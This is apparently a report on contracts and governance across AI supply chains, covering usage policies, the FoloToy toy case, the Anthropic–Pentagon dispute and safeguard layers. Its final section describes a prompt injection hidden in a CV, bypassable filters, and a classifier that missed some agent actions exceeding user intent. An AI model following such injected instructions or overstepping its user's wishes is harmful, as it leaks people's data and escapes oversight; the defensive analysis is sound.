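Both designs assume that the legal provider knows its suppliers before launch, but an AI agent may choose some suppliers while it is working. Suppose the consultancy lets the assistant search the web to check applicants' work histories. The assistant marks an applicant down because an outdated business directory lists a company as closed in a year when she says she worked there. The directory's operator does not know that the directory has influenced a hiring decision.

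Direct agreements fail here because nobody knew in advance which website the assistant would consult. Passing information from each supplier to the next also fails, because the directory has no contract with anyone in the chain. The open-source exception doesn't settle the matter, because many web services are free to use but few have an open-source licence. Schnurr leaves open whether Article 25(4) covers them.

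Under Schnurr's contract condition, the directory's operator would owe the consultancy nothing. That seems fair to the operator, which never agreed to take part in recruitment, but the consultancy would still be responsible for the assistant's accuracy. The consultancy could restrict the assistant to a short list of services it has agreements with and record every call. The assistant would find less information, but the consultancy would know where it came from.

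Even complete documentation of every model would not be enough for a system that combines several agents. Schnurr points out that the interaction between agents can produce behaviour that none of the models shows alone.

### What developers disclose in practice

Two studies have measured how much of this information companies make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, partly with an AI agent. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond to the scores.

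The average score was 40.69. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 58 a year earlier, but the drop is a poor measure of how much disclosure declined because 55 indicators were new and only nine stayed the same.

An integrator can learn more from the individual indicators than from the totals. All 13 developers published a change log, though at least six disclosed no rules for naming and retiring versions. Four evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results at release. Only three published evidence on how well their safeguards work, and none gave outsiders the means to repeat those tests. An integrator can therefore usually find out that a model has changed, but seldom how reliable its built-in protections are.

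Developers that publish their models' weights were not always open about everything else. Among them, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

These scores may understate what paying customers receive, since Article 53 lets developers share documentation privately. The index also assessed the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, three months before Article 53 began to apply. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that developers increasingly share information privately, which could help the consultancy but not applicants.

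Information about finished products is also scarce. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents, most of them built on OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's models. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public information and correspondence with the companies up to the end of 2025. Of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 (56%) were empty. For agents sold to businesses, 66% were empty. Companies disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and only four agents had their own safety documentation.

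An empty field means the researchers found nothing public, so a company may have run tests without publishing them. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of them provided substantive comments. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers may get false assurance from documents that cover only the underlying model. In the recruitment case, the developer's documentation could be excellent and still omit the consultancy's instruction to reward "steady progression".

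### Reconstructing a disputed decision

Missing information matters most when someone challenges a result. For example, an applicant rejected in March might ask in September why the assistant ranked her low, after the cloud platform switched to a newer model in June. To explain the ranking, the consultancy needs to know which model, instructions and settings produced it.

The Act requires the legal provider of a high-risk system to keep the system's automatic logs, but only those under its control. Schnurr notes that a company that reaches a model over the internet typically has no access to the supplier's logs. The company's own logs may not be enough, since according to Piernot, business software often records an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the documents retrieved or the settings. The consultancy could then prove that the applicant received a low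 score but not explain why.

The consultancy can fix much of this itself by storing its instructions, the scoring settings and the model version it requested with every ranking. It cannot record changes that the developer or platform makes without telling it, or the workings of a filter it doesn't run. It also can't rely on the platform to keep copies of prompts and outputs. AWS, for example, stores neither for some models. Before the first application arrives, the contract therefore has to require notice of changes and access to any supplier logs, because nobody can recreate missing records once an applicant complains.

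## Setting limits on use and passing them down the chain

The contracts that give the consultancy information from its suppliers also restrict what it and its clients may do with the model. Most of these restrictions come from the developer's usage policy, the public rules that customers accept when they sign up. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* made the usage policy part of the contract by referring to it, so a company could agree to the policy without reading it.

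### What the policies ban and what they allow with safeguards

The large developers agree most closely on outright bans. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) all forbid customers to use the models for child sexual abuse, violent extremism, self-harm or intimate images made without consent. Google allows exceptions to some bans in certain cases, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Refreshes Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, and OpenAI can exempt specific partners from some restrictions. Anthropic can agree different limits with government customers, but it has still ended up in a dispute with the US military over those limits.

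OpenAI and Anthropic differ more on uses that need permission or safeguards:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement | Requires its prior approval | Bans making or suggesting decisions such as whom to arrest or charge |
| Sexually explicit content | Bans some kinds, and any exposure of minors to it | Bans it for everyone |
| Decisions about jobs | Requires human review of high-stakes automated actions | Requires review by a qualified person, and notice to the people concerned |
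| Products for minors | Allows them if they keep out age-inappropriate content | Allows them under additional guidelines |
| Response to a breach | Loss of access or other penalties, with a right of appeal | Warning, slower or limited access, suspension or termination |

Anthropic's policy covers the recruitment assistant because it lists screening and ranking job candidates as a high-risk use. A qualified person with authority to change the result must review it before the employer acts on it. On a strict reading, someone must review every application that the employer would reject because of a low rank. At three minutes each, 40,000 reviews a year would take 2,000 hours. That is more than one full-time recruiter works, and the employer bought the assistant to save that time. The employer might argue that it's enough for a recruiter to review the ranking as a whole. The policy doesn't settle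 this, so the consultancy should ask Anthropic before promising the employer any savings.

OpenAI's policy is harder to apply to the assistant. It requires human review of high-stakes actions in employment, which implies that customers may use the models in hiring. But it also bans evaluating individuals based on their "personal traits", and the ban includes profiling. The assistant's scoring counts as profiling under the EU AI Act. However, a work history is arguably not a personal trait, and OpenAI probably didn't intend to ban all ranking of applicants. A consultancy should still get OpenAI's answer in writing before building a €600,000 product that depends on this interpretation.

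The rules can also change during a contract. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to outputs shown to consumers and exempted dealings between businesses. A ranking seen only by recruiters was arguably exempt. The current policy applies to anyone who uses the model for a high-risk recommendation, so an employer may now have a duty to review rankings even though its assistant hasn't changed.

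### One rule passed through three contracts

A contract normally binds only the parties that agreed to it. Anthropic says its policy also applies to customers of cloud platforms and authorised resellers, and to the end users of products built on its models. If those users have no agreement with Anthropic, the company can enforce the policy mainly through its power over the business that gave them access.

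Developers therefore make their customers responsible for what others do with the model. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers a set of medical models, forbids customers to use the models for banned purposes or to "allow others" to do so. OpenAI's *Service Terms* require anyone who builds a customised version of ChatGPT to ensure that it complies with the usage policy. Companies also need OpenAI's approval before they give others direct access to its models, but not to offer an ordinary product that runs on one.

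A customer that answers for others needs a way to control them. The usual tool is a flow-down clause, a contract term that obliges a buyer to impose the same rules on its own customers. Suppose the developer in the recruitment case requires a qualified person to review each application before the employer rejects it. The rule reaches the employer through three contracts:

1. The developer's contract with the cloud platform obliges the platform to bind its customers to the usage policy.
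2. The platform's terms oblige the consultancy to follow the policy and to write the same rules into its contracts with clients.
3. The consultancy's contract obliges the employer to have a qualified recruiter carry out the review, and lets the consultancy suspend the assistant if the employer doesn't.

The same contracts allow the consultancy to suspend the employer's access if the employer rejects people automatically. If the consultancy does nothing, the platform or the developer can cut off the consultancy, which might also stop the products it runs for other clients. The consultancy therefore has a strong reason to enforce the rule, even against a client it wants to keep happy.

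The arrangement fails if one contract omits the clause. Suppose the consultancy forgets it in the third contract, and the employer sets the assistant to reject the lowest-ranked 30,000 applications overnight. The employer may be breaking the law, but it has not broken its contract, so the consultancy has no contractual right to make it stop. The consultancy has also breached its own contract with the platform.

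Weak wording is harder to notice. If the third contract asks recruiters to review applications "where practicable", they may read the top 2,000 and reject the other 38,000 unread. This takes 100 hours, while reading all 40,000 would take 2,000 hours. The recruiters have arguably kept to the client contract but not to the developer's policy.

A clause can also become outdated if it refers to the policy as it stood on the day of signing, because later changes then don't apply to the client. Saved copies of a policy can cause a similar problem. Databricks, a cloud platform for data and AI, hosts a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) marked effective 29 October 2025. A customer relying on that copy would miss OpenAI's revised requirements for high-stakes uses, which took effect in November 2026.

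Even a complete clause has little effect if the client never sees the policy. The employer's lawyers may accept a link in an annex that no recruiter opens. Other buyers can't look up the policy because they don't know whose model they are using. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* describes a letter that makes this complaint about talking toys.

A model developer may not know that a product uses its model. The toy company Alilo advertises a toy that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Alilo may have bought access through another company, or its advertising may be wrong.

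The consultancy can avoid most of these failures by writing the rules themselves into the client's contract, in words that recruiters understand, and requiring the client to adopt later changes. It then has to read each new version of the policy and tell its clients what has changed.

### The FoloToy case

The case of a talking teddy bear shows what happens when an integrator breaks the developer's rules. FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker, built OpenAI's GPT-4o model into the bear, called Kumma, and sold it directly to consumers for $99.

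On 13 November 2025, the US consumer group PIRG published *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, in which Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) report tests of AI toys. The researchers bought four toys but could fully test only three, because the fourth could not stay connected to the internet. The three were Kumma, Grok (a plush rocket from Curio) and Miko 3 (a small robot). The researchers looked for inappropriate content and features that encourage long use, and examined privacy and parental controls. To test content, they asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

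Kumma did worst on content. It told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it sometimes added that they should ask an adult. In longer conversations it explained sexual fetishes in detail and introduced sexual topics that the researchers had not mentioned. It gave all these answers on its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Owners could also choose other models on a web page. When the researchers selected Mistral Large, which OpenAI's policy could not cover because the French company Mistral developed it, Kumma explained step by step how to light a match.

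Murray and colleagues present these answers as a sample, because the toys didn't always answer a question the same way each time. They also concede that a child is unlikely to ask about sex the way the researchers did. The comparison between toys is still informative, because Grok and Miko 3 refused most of the questions about dangerous objects and usually avoided those about sex. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so its rocket may also run on an OpenAI model. If it does, the same usage policy applied to both toys, and the difference probably came from the safeguards each toymaker added.

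OpenAI's policy already required companies to keep minors safe and not expose them to sexual content. When PIRG asked about toys for the report, OpenAI pointed to these rules and said it monitored use and gave companies tools to detect harmful content. PIRG could not establish whether companies had to use the tools. FoloToy did not have to register its bear with OpenAI before selling it. OpenAI had dropped its requirement to register applications in November 2022 and relied on monitoring instead, according to the change log in its usage policies.

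On 14 November, a day after the test results were published, PIRG said that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* reports that FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma but then halted sales of all its products. FoloToy later wrote that the halt "was not a regulatory requirement".

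By 25 November, FoloToy was gradually putting its toys back on sale after "a full week" of testing and review, according to MustShareNews' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*. The company said it had strengthened its content moderation and safety rules. When PIRG retested Kumma in December, the bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes. Stricter rules, a different model or both could explain the improvement.

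Reports conflict on which model the bear used after its return. FoloToy's website named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by China's ByteDance, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. But Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* found a statement on the site that the toys ran on GPT-4o. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, saw two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the models owners could choose, and inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy confirmed this.

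OpenAI later contradicted that inference. In March 2026, FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked (Landymore, *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*). The public evidence doesn't show whether FoloToy advertised a model it didn't use, opened a new account under another name, or ran one of the models whose weights OpenAI has published, which do not include GPT-5.1.

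If FoloToy did move to Coze, it replaced its supplier within two weeks. Even if it did not, the bear had already offered Mistral's model alongside OpenAI's. OpenAI could withdraw its own model but could not keep the bear off the market.

### Whether to leave enforcement to developers

The FoloToy case supports leaving enforcement to developers in one respect, because OpenAI acted within a day without needing a court or a regulator. It could act even though it is a US company and FoloToy is in Singapore. Kumma also depends on an online model, so a suspension can affect bears that families have already bought, while a halt to sales cannot. A regulator would often need longer to investigate, and Public Citizen complains in *AI is not a Toy* that AI toys have virtually no regulatory oversight. Developers can also change their policies faster than most legislatures can change a law.

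But OpenAI acted only after outsiders had found the problem. PIRG discovered it with only a $99 bear and some long conversations. OpenAI said it monitored use for violations, so either its monitoring missed the conversations or the company did not act on them. PIRG's R.J. Cross, quoted by Fairplay, said the toy companies could easily have spotted many of the problems if they had looked more carefully. FoloToy was better placed than OpenAI to test the finished bear, but OpenAI could have asked for the results.

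In March 2026, PIRG testers signed up with five developers to check how much they ask before giving a company access. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions about the planned product. Only Anthropic asked how the testers would use its models or whether the product was for minors. The testers then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

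A stricter policy doesn't solve this problem if nobody checks that companies follow it. Google forbids companies to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys advertised as running on Google's Gemini models. Either Google has not enforced its ban against these companies or their advertising is false, and parents can't tell which. PIRG found more than two dozen toys online advertised as running on leading models, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*.

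Developers also have commercial reasons to treat customers differently. OpenAI probably lost little revenue by suspending FoloToy. Suspending Mattel, the maker of Barbie and a strategic partner of OpenAI, would cost it far more. The Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published a letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, questioning why OpenAI made the agreement with Mattel while advising that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13. The risk of bad publicity is a reason to be stricter with Mattel, since a scandal there would embarrass OpenAI more than one at FoloToy. Nobody outside OpenAI can know whether revenue or publicity would matter more to it.

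Private enforcement also leaves the public with little information. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension, and four months later people who bought the bear still could not tell which model it used. The suspended company has few protections, since OpenAI decides any appeal. A regulator can require a company to disclose facts and can apply the same rule whichever model a toy uses. PIRG wants regulators to enforce existing law against unsafe AI toys, according to Combs (2025).

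Developers can therefore stop a known breach quickly, but there is little reason to rely on them to find breaches or to protect the public from an integrator that changes supplier. A regulator has to do that, and outsiders need to be able to test products. Developers could still do more before launch at low cost. They could ask every new customer whether its product is for children or will help decide who gets a job, keep a list of those that say yes, and test some of their products. Some companies would lie, but lying would give the developer a clear reason to cut them off.

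A fast sanction is also a business risk for the employer. If another of the consultancy's clients breaks the rules and the developer suspends the consultancy's account, the recruitment assistant could stop working in the middle of a hiring round. The employer should ask for a separate account, notice of any suspension and a tested replacement model. It should not copy FoloToy's quick return, because a new model could rank parents returning to work even lower than the old one did.

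## When the client rejects the developer's limits

OpenAI could cut off a small toymaker within a day, but Anthropic had much less power over the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In late 2025 the Department demanded that Anthropic drop its remaining limits on military use of its model, Claude. Anthropic kept two of them, and the Department banned Claude from its supply chain. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the Department was allowed to impose the ban.

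### The chain of contracts

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, partly through other companies' products. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic supplied the model to the Department or to a prime contractor, a company with its own contract with the Department. The order also states that the companies whose platforms carried Claude agreed to a usage policy that Anthropic had written for military work.

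The best-known of these companies is Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. The military has used Claude mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). In this arrangement, Anthropic was the developer, Palantir the integrator and the Department the client. Anthropic also had a direct agreement with the Department from July 2025, worth up to $200 million over two years.

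The military policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. For example, it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human oversight. The ban on autonomous warfare still allowed much military use. The Washington Examiner reports that US forces relied heavily on Claude to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military says that humans make the final decisions.

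Anthropic depended on the contracts to enforce both bans because it had no technical means of doing so. It could not see the Department's prompts, and it could not change a model or shut it down once the Department was running it.

### The Venezuela raid and the exchange with Palantir

In January 2026, US forces reportedly used Claude in a raid to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand* (Gioino, 2026) gives two accounts of what followed. In press reports, a senior Anthropic official asked a Palantir executive how the military had used Claude, and the executive took the question as disapproval and passed it on to the Pentagon. In Anthropic's account, the company had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, nor had it raised concerns with any industry partner beyond routine conversations about strictly technical matters.

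The two accounts could describe the same conversation, since a technical question can sound like a complaint. The California court considered what appears to be this exchange, though its order names neither Palantir nor Venezuela. It found that the government's record did not show whether the Anthropic executive had doubted that Claude could do the task or had objected on moral or legal grounds. Nobody identified anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department before the ban that the company had no objection.

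It is also unclear whether the raid could have breached the contract. Gioino reports that Anthropic also banned "lethal" and "kinetic" uses. If so, any direct use of its model in the shooting would probably have been a violation. The court order mentions no such ban. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Department, wrote that the contract with the prime contractor clearly permitted the use that Anthropic had questioned. If he was right, Anthropic's terms did not limit the Department in the raid, but the Department had learned that its supplier might question how it used the model.

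### From a contract term to a ban

The main disagreement began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Department's GenAI.mil platform. The Department asked for the right, for itself and its contractors and subcontractors, to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Such a term lets the client use the model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

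On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He also expected Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months while officials found a replacement.

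A supply-chain risk designation lets the Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, mainly to prevent sabotage and spying. Hegseth made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the President's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under one of the two laws while the case continued.

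The designation under the second law remained in force because the federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war. They did not rule on whether the designation was legal, but they agreed to hear the case quickly.

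On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and held the first designation unlawful. The appeals court upheld the second by two votes to one on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it likely to agree. At the start of December 2026, the Department's exclusion of Claude therefore still stands under the second law.

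### What the courts decided

The two rulings concern different laws and disagree about why the Department acted. The appeals court's reasons below come from *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law on national security systems (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
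| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, because the law is aimed at covert sabotage, and Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms | Yes, the Department had "ample support" for this conclusion |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public | The Department acted because Anthropic refused a term it considered essential |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
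| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation upheld |

The judges also considered different technical risks. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access, and noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings are opaque. The appeals court majority pointed to the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped government users from completing a task. Lin's finding about access doesn't answer the majority's concern, because a model can refuse a request without its developer intervening.

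The evidence for this risk is modest, though. In the one incident that Lin's order describes, a US health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The Department and its cloud suppliers also test each new version before they use it, which should reveal many unwanted refusals. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so replacing Claude would reduce the risk only if the new model refused less.

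Neither court decided whether AI should control weapons or monitor a population, or whether a developer should have a say. Lin accepted that the Department could choose any supplier. The majority in Washington came closer to these questions when it wrote that the President and the Secretary must balance the competing risks, but it was deciding what the Department may exclude from its own systems. Its ruling does not oblige Anthropic to sell Claude for all lawful uses.

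### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that law and elected officials already control what the military may do, and that voters can replace a president but not the head of a software company. If every supplier added its own rules, commanders would have to know which model each tool ran on before using it, and to interpret phrases such as "mass surveillance", possibly in the middle of an operation. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Department call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but a phone call would be a poor way to resolve an urgent case.

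Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a company may decline the government's business, but creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, which is allied with the administration, and he filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals case. The point still holds, and the appeals court also took it seriously, describing how overly constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

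The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said in February that it had no interest in the two uses Anthropic banned, which were mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the bans would have had little practical effect on the Department, and it objected mainly to letting a supplier impose them.

Based on its training and tests, Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. A manufacturer that knows its product is unfit for a purpose has good reason to refuse to sell it for that purpose. However, this argument applies only to the current version of Claude. The Department could run its own tests, and a later version might pass them. A developer that sets a limit based on reliability should therefore state what evidence would lead it to lift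 the limit.

Anthropic's main concern about surveillance was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "all lawful uses" would include things legislators had never considered. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a point about reliability. Existing law may well have this gap, but developers have no special authority to say how a country should balance security and privacy. Congress does, and a law would bind every supplier, while Anthropic's terms affect only Claude.

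Until Congress acts, Anthropic can still decline to take part. An elected government can decide what its military does without every company having to supply the means, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The refusal was so disruptive because the Department already depended on Claude, which in February was the only large language model authorised on its classified networks. The same two limits would have caused far less trouble if a second model had been ready.

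### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. But Gioino reported on 21 February that only xAI, of those suppliers, had agreed to "all lawful purposes", and that OpenAI and Google still had usage restrictions.

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department soon after the ban on Anthropic (Kapoor, 2026, *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic*). According to the extracts OpenAI published, the Department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a statement that the Department would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said it would keep its own technical safeguards.

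OpenAI's terms mention the same two dangers as Anthropic's but differ from them, most clearly on weapons. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons applied even where the law allowed them, whereas OpenAI's clause prohibits only what the law or the Department's rules already forbid. OpenAI may have gained more from its technical safeguards than from its wording, since Anthropic had strict terms but no way to enforce them. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor that had just won the business his company was losing.

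### The General Services Administration's clause

The dispute concerned one department, but civilian agencies may also come to insist on "any lawful use" terms. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the US government, proposed a contract clause on AI. The draft would let the government use an AI system for any lawful government purpose, and the system could not refuse a task because of the contractor's or its supplier's policies. The contractor would be responsible for its suppliers' compliance, even though the suppliers had not signed the government contract.

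Suppose an integrator sells an agency a tool for analysing case files, built on a model whose developer prohibits using it to suggest whom to arrest. An investigator lawfully asks for such a suggestion, and the model refuses. That refusal, which the developer trained into the model, puts the integrator in breach of its government contract. If the integrator finds a way around the refusal, it breaks the developer's policy and may lose access to the model.

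One argument for putting this duty on the contractor is that the agency deals with a single company, which chose the model and could have chosen another. The clause also gives integrators a strong reason to compare the two sets of terms before they bid. But it makes them answer for limits they can't change, and a small integrator has little chance of negotiating an exception with a large developer. The clause would therefore push integrators towards developers that accept "any lawful use".

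GSA took comments on the draft clause until early April 2026. It was still a proposal then, so a contractor needs to check whether its contract or tender now includes it, and in what form.

### What an integrator can do

Integrators were among the first affected by the ban on Anthropic. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts, frozen partnerships and received no clear guidance on products that already contained Claude's work. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

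A defence contractor is not allowed to build Claude into the systems covered by the surviving designation. It can apparently still use Claude for unrelated customers, because Lin struck down Hegseth's wider order and the government conceded that no law supported it.

The same kind of conflict can arise without a war. Suppose the employer's standard purchasing terms let it use the recruitment assistant for any lawful purpose. The developer requires a qualified person to review each application before the employer rejects it, but the employer's lawyers conclude that the law requires less. If the consultancy signs both contracts unchanged, it promises the employer a use of the assistant that the developer prohibits.

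The cheapest solution is to write the developer's limit into the employer's contract as an explicit exception that overrides the purchasing terms. The employer can then decide before it pays whether the assistant is still worth €600,000. The consultancy should include this exception by default, even if it loses some sales.

If the employer refuses the developer's limits, the consultancy can ask the developer for different terms. Anthropic relaxed its policy for military customers, but the consultancy is too small to count on similar treatment. Any exception should be in writing and cover the employer as well as the consultancy.

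The consultancy could also use another model, either for the whole assistant or only for the disputed task. It would have to test the ranking again, and the second developer may have a similar rule. A model with public weights is another option, if the consultancy can supply the missing safeguards and comply with the licence. If none of these options works, it should turn down the contract.

Both the developer and the client will question the integrator when something goes wrong, so it is risky for the integrator to sign both contracts and hope nobody notices that they conflict. Doing so can be tempting, especially where the developer cannot see how the client uses the model. Palantir had to interpret its supplier's question about its client's operation, and became part of the dispute by passing the question on.

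Even an integrator whose contracts with the developer and the client are consistent needs a plan for losing its model, because either party can change its terms later. The Department allowed itself about six months to remove Claude. The consultancy and the employer could agree on a similar period for switching to their tested replacement.

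## Putting safeguards in the right layer

A contract can forbid a harmful act, but only a safeguard in the system or in how people work with it can stop the act. Developers, integrators and clients can place safeguards in six layers: the model's training, filters, the integrator's instructions, permissions, approval steps, and the client's procedures and backups.

Suppose an applicant hides white text in a CV, telling the recruitment assistant to email every other applicant's details to an outside address. This attack is a prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text it should only read. Somebody at each layer has a chance to prevent the leak or reduce the harm.

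### What each layer can stop

The developer can train the model to ignore instructions inside documents and to refuse plainly harmful requests, which protects every product built on the model. Training helps much less when the harm depends on facts the model doesn't have, such as whether the outside address belongs to a thief or to the employer's payroll firm.

The developer or the cloud platform can also run filters, which are separate programs that block suspicious prompts and outputs. These can catch known attacks and obviously dangerous content, but a harmful command often looks ordinary. A command to delete a database looks the same whether or not anyone still needs the data. *LLM Safety and Controls*, Cursor's guide for customers of its coding tool, says that the model companies' safety systems "are not security boundaries" because people can trick or bypass them.

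The consultancy writes the assistant's instructions and could add a line telling it never to send email. This takes almost no effort and makes a harmful attempt less likely, but it can't rule one out.

Permissions determine which files, tools and accounts the assistant can use. The employer issues the accounts and the consultancy decides which to connect. If the assistant has no email account and can open only the CV it is scoring, it cannot carry out the instruction in the hidden line. But permissions cannot prevent misuse of access that the assistant needs for its work. Because it must be able to record scores, it can also record wrong ones.

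Some actions that the assistant must be able to take are hard to undo, such as sending rejection letters. For these, the consultancy can make the software pause and ask a recruiter for approval. This fails if the recruiter clicks "yes" without reading the request, or can't tell from it what will happen.

The last layer is the client's own procedures and backups. The employer can keep passwords off computers where AI agents run and store a second copy of its applicant records elsewhere. A backup lets the employer restore deleted records, but it can't undo a leak, since the employer can't take back 40,000 CVs once they have been emailed to a stranger.

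### Why an instruction is weaker than a permission

The model receives an instruction as text, along with the rest of its input, such as the CV, the recruiter's request and any error messages, and generates a likely continuation. Training makes it probable that the continuation will follow the instruction, but nothing guarantees it. A long task, an unusual error or a well-written attack can cause the model not to follow the instruction.

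A permission works outside the model. When the assistant tries to delete a record, the database checks whether the assistant's account is allowed to do so and rejects the command if it isn't, regardless of what the CV contained or how the model reached its decision.

Cursor makes the same distinction in its guide, which describes the rules that customers write for its agent as "suggestions, not guarantees" and recommends combining them with hard controls. One example is a hook, a small program that inspects each command before it runs and can block it. Hooks are more dependable than instructions, but they stop only what the people who wrote them anticipated. A hook that checks for the word "delete" may miss a script that uses a different command to delete files. Withholding permission to delete in the database itself is therefore safer than checking for forbidden commands before they reach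 it.

Withholding a permission works only if the agent can't get the same access another way. By default, Cursor's agent runs on the user's own computer and can read any file the user can read. If one of those files contains a password for another system, the agent can in effect do anything that password allows.

### The limits of approval steps

Asking a person to approve every action soon becomes ineffective. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of the coding agent accept 93% of permission requests and over time stop paying close attention. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness by itself, but a person who has approved dozens of harmless commands is poorly prepared to notice a bad one.

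Anthropic built a classifier, a second model that reviews an agent's riskier actions in the user's place. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also let through 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says the classifier should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

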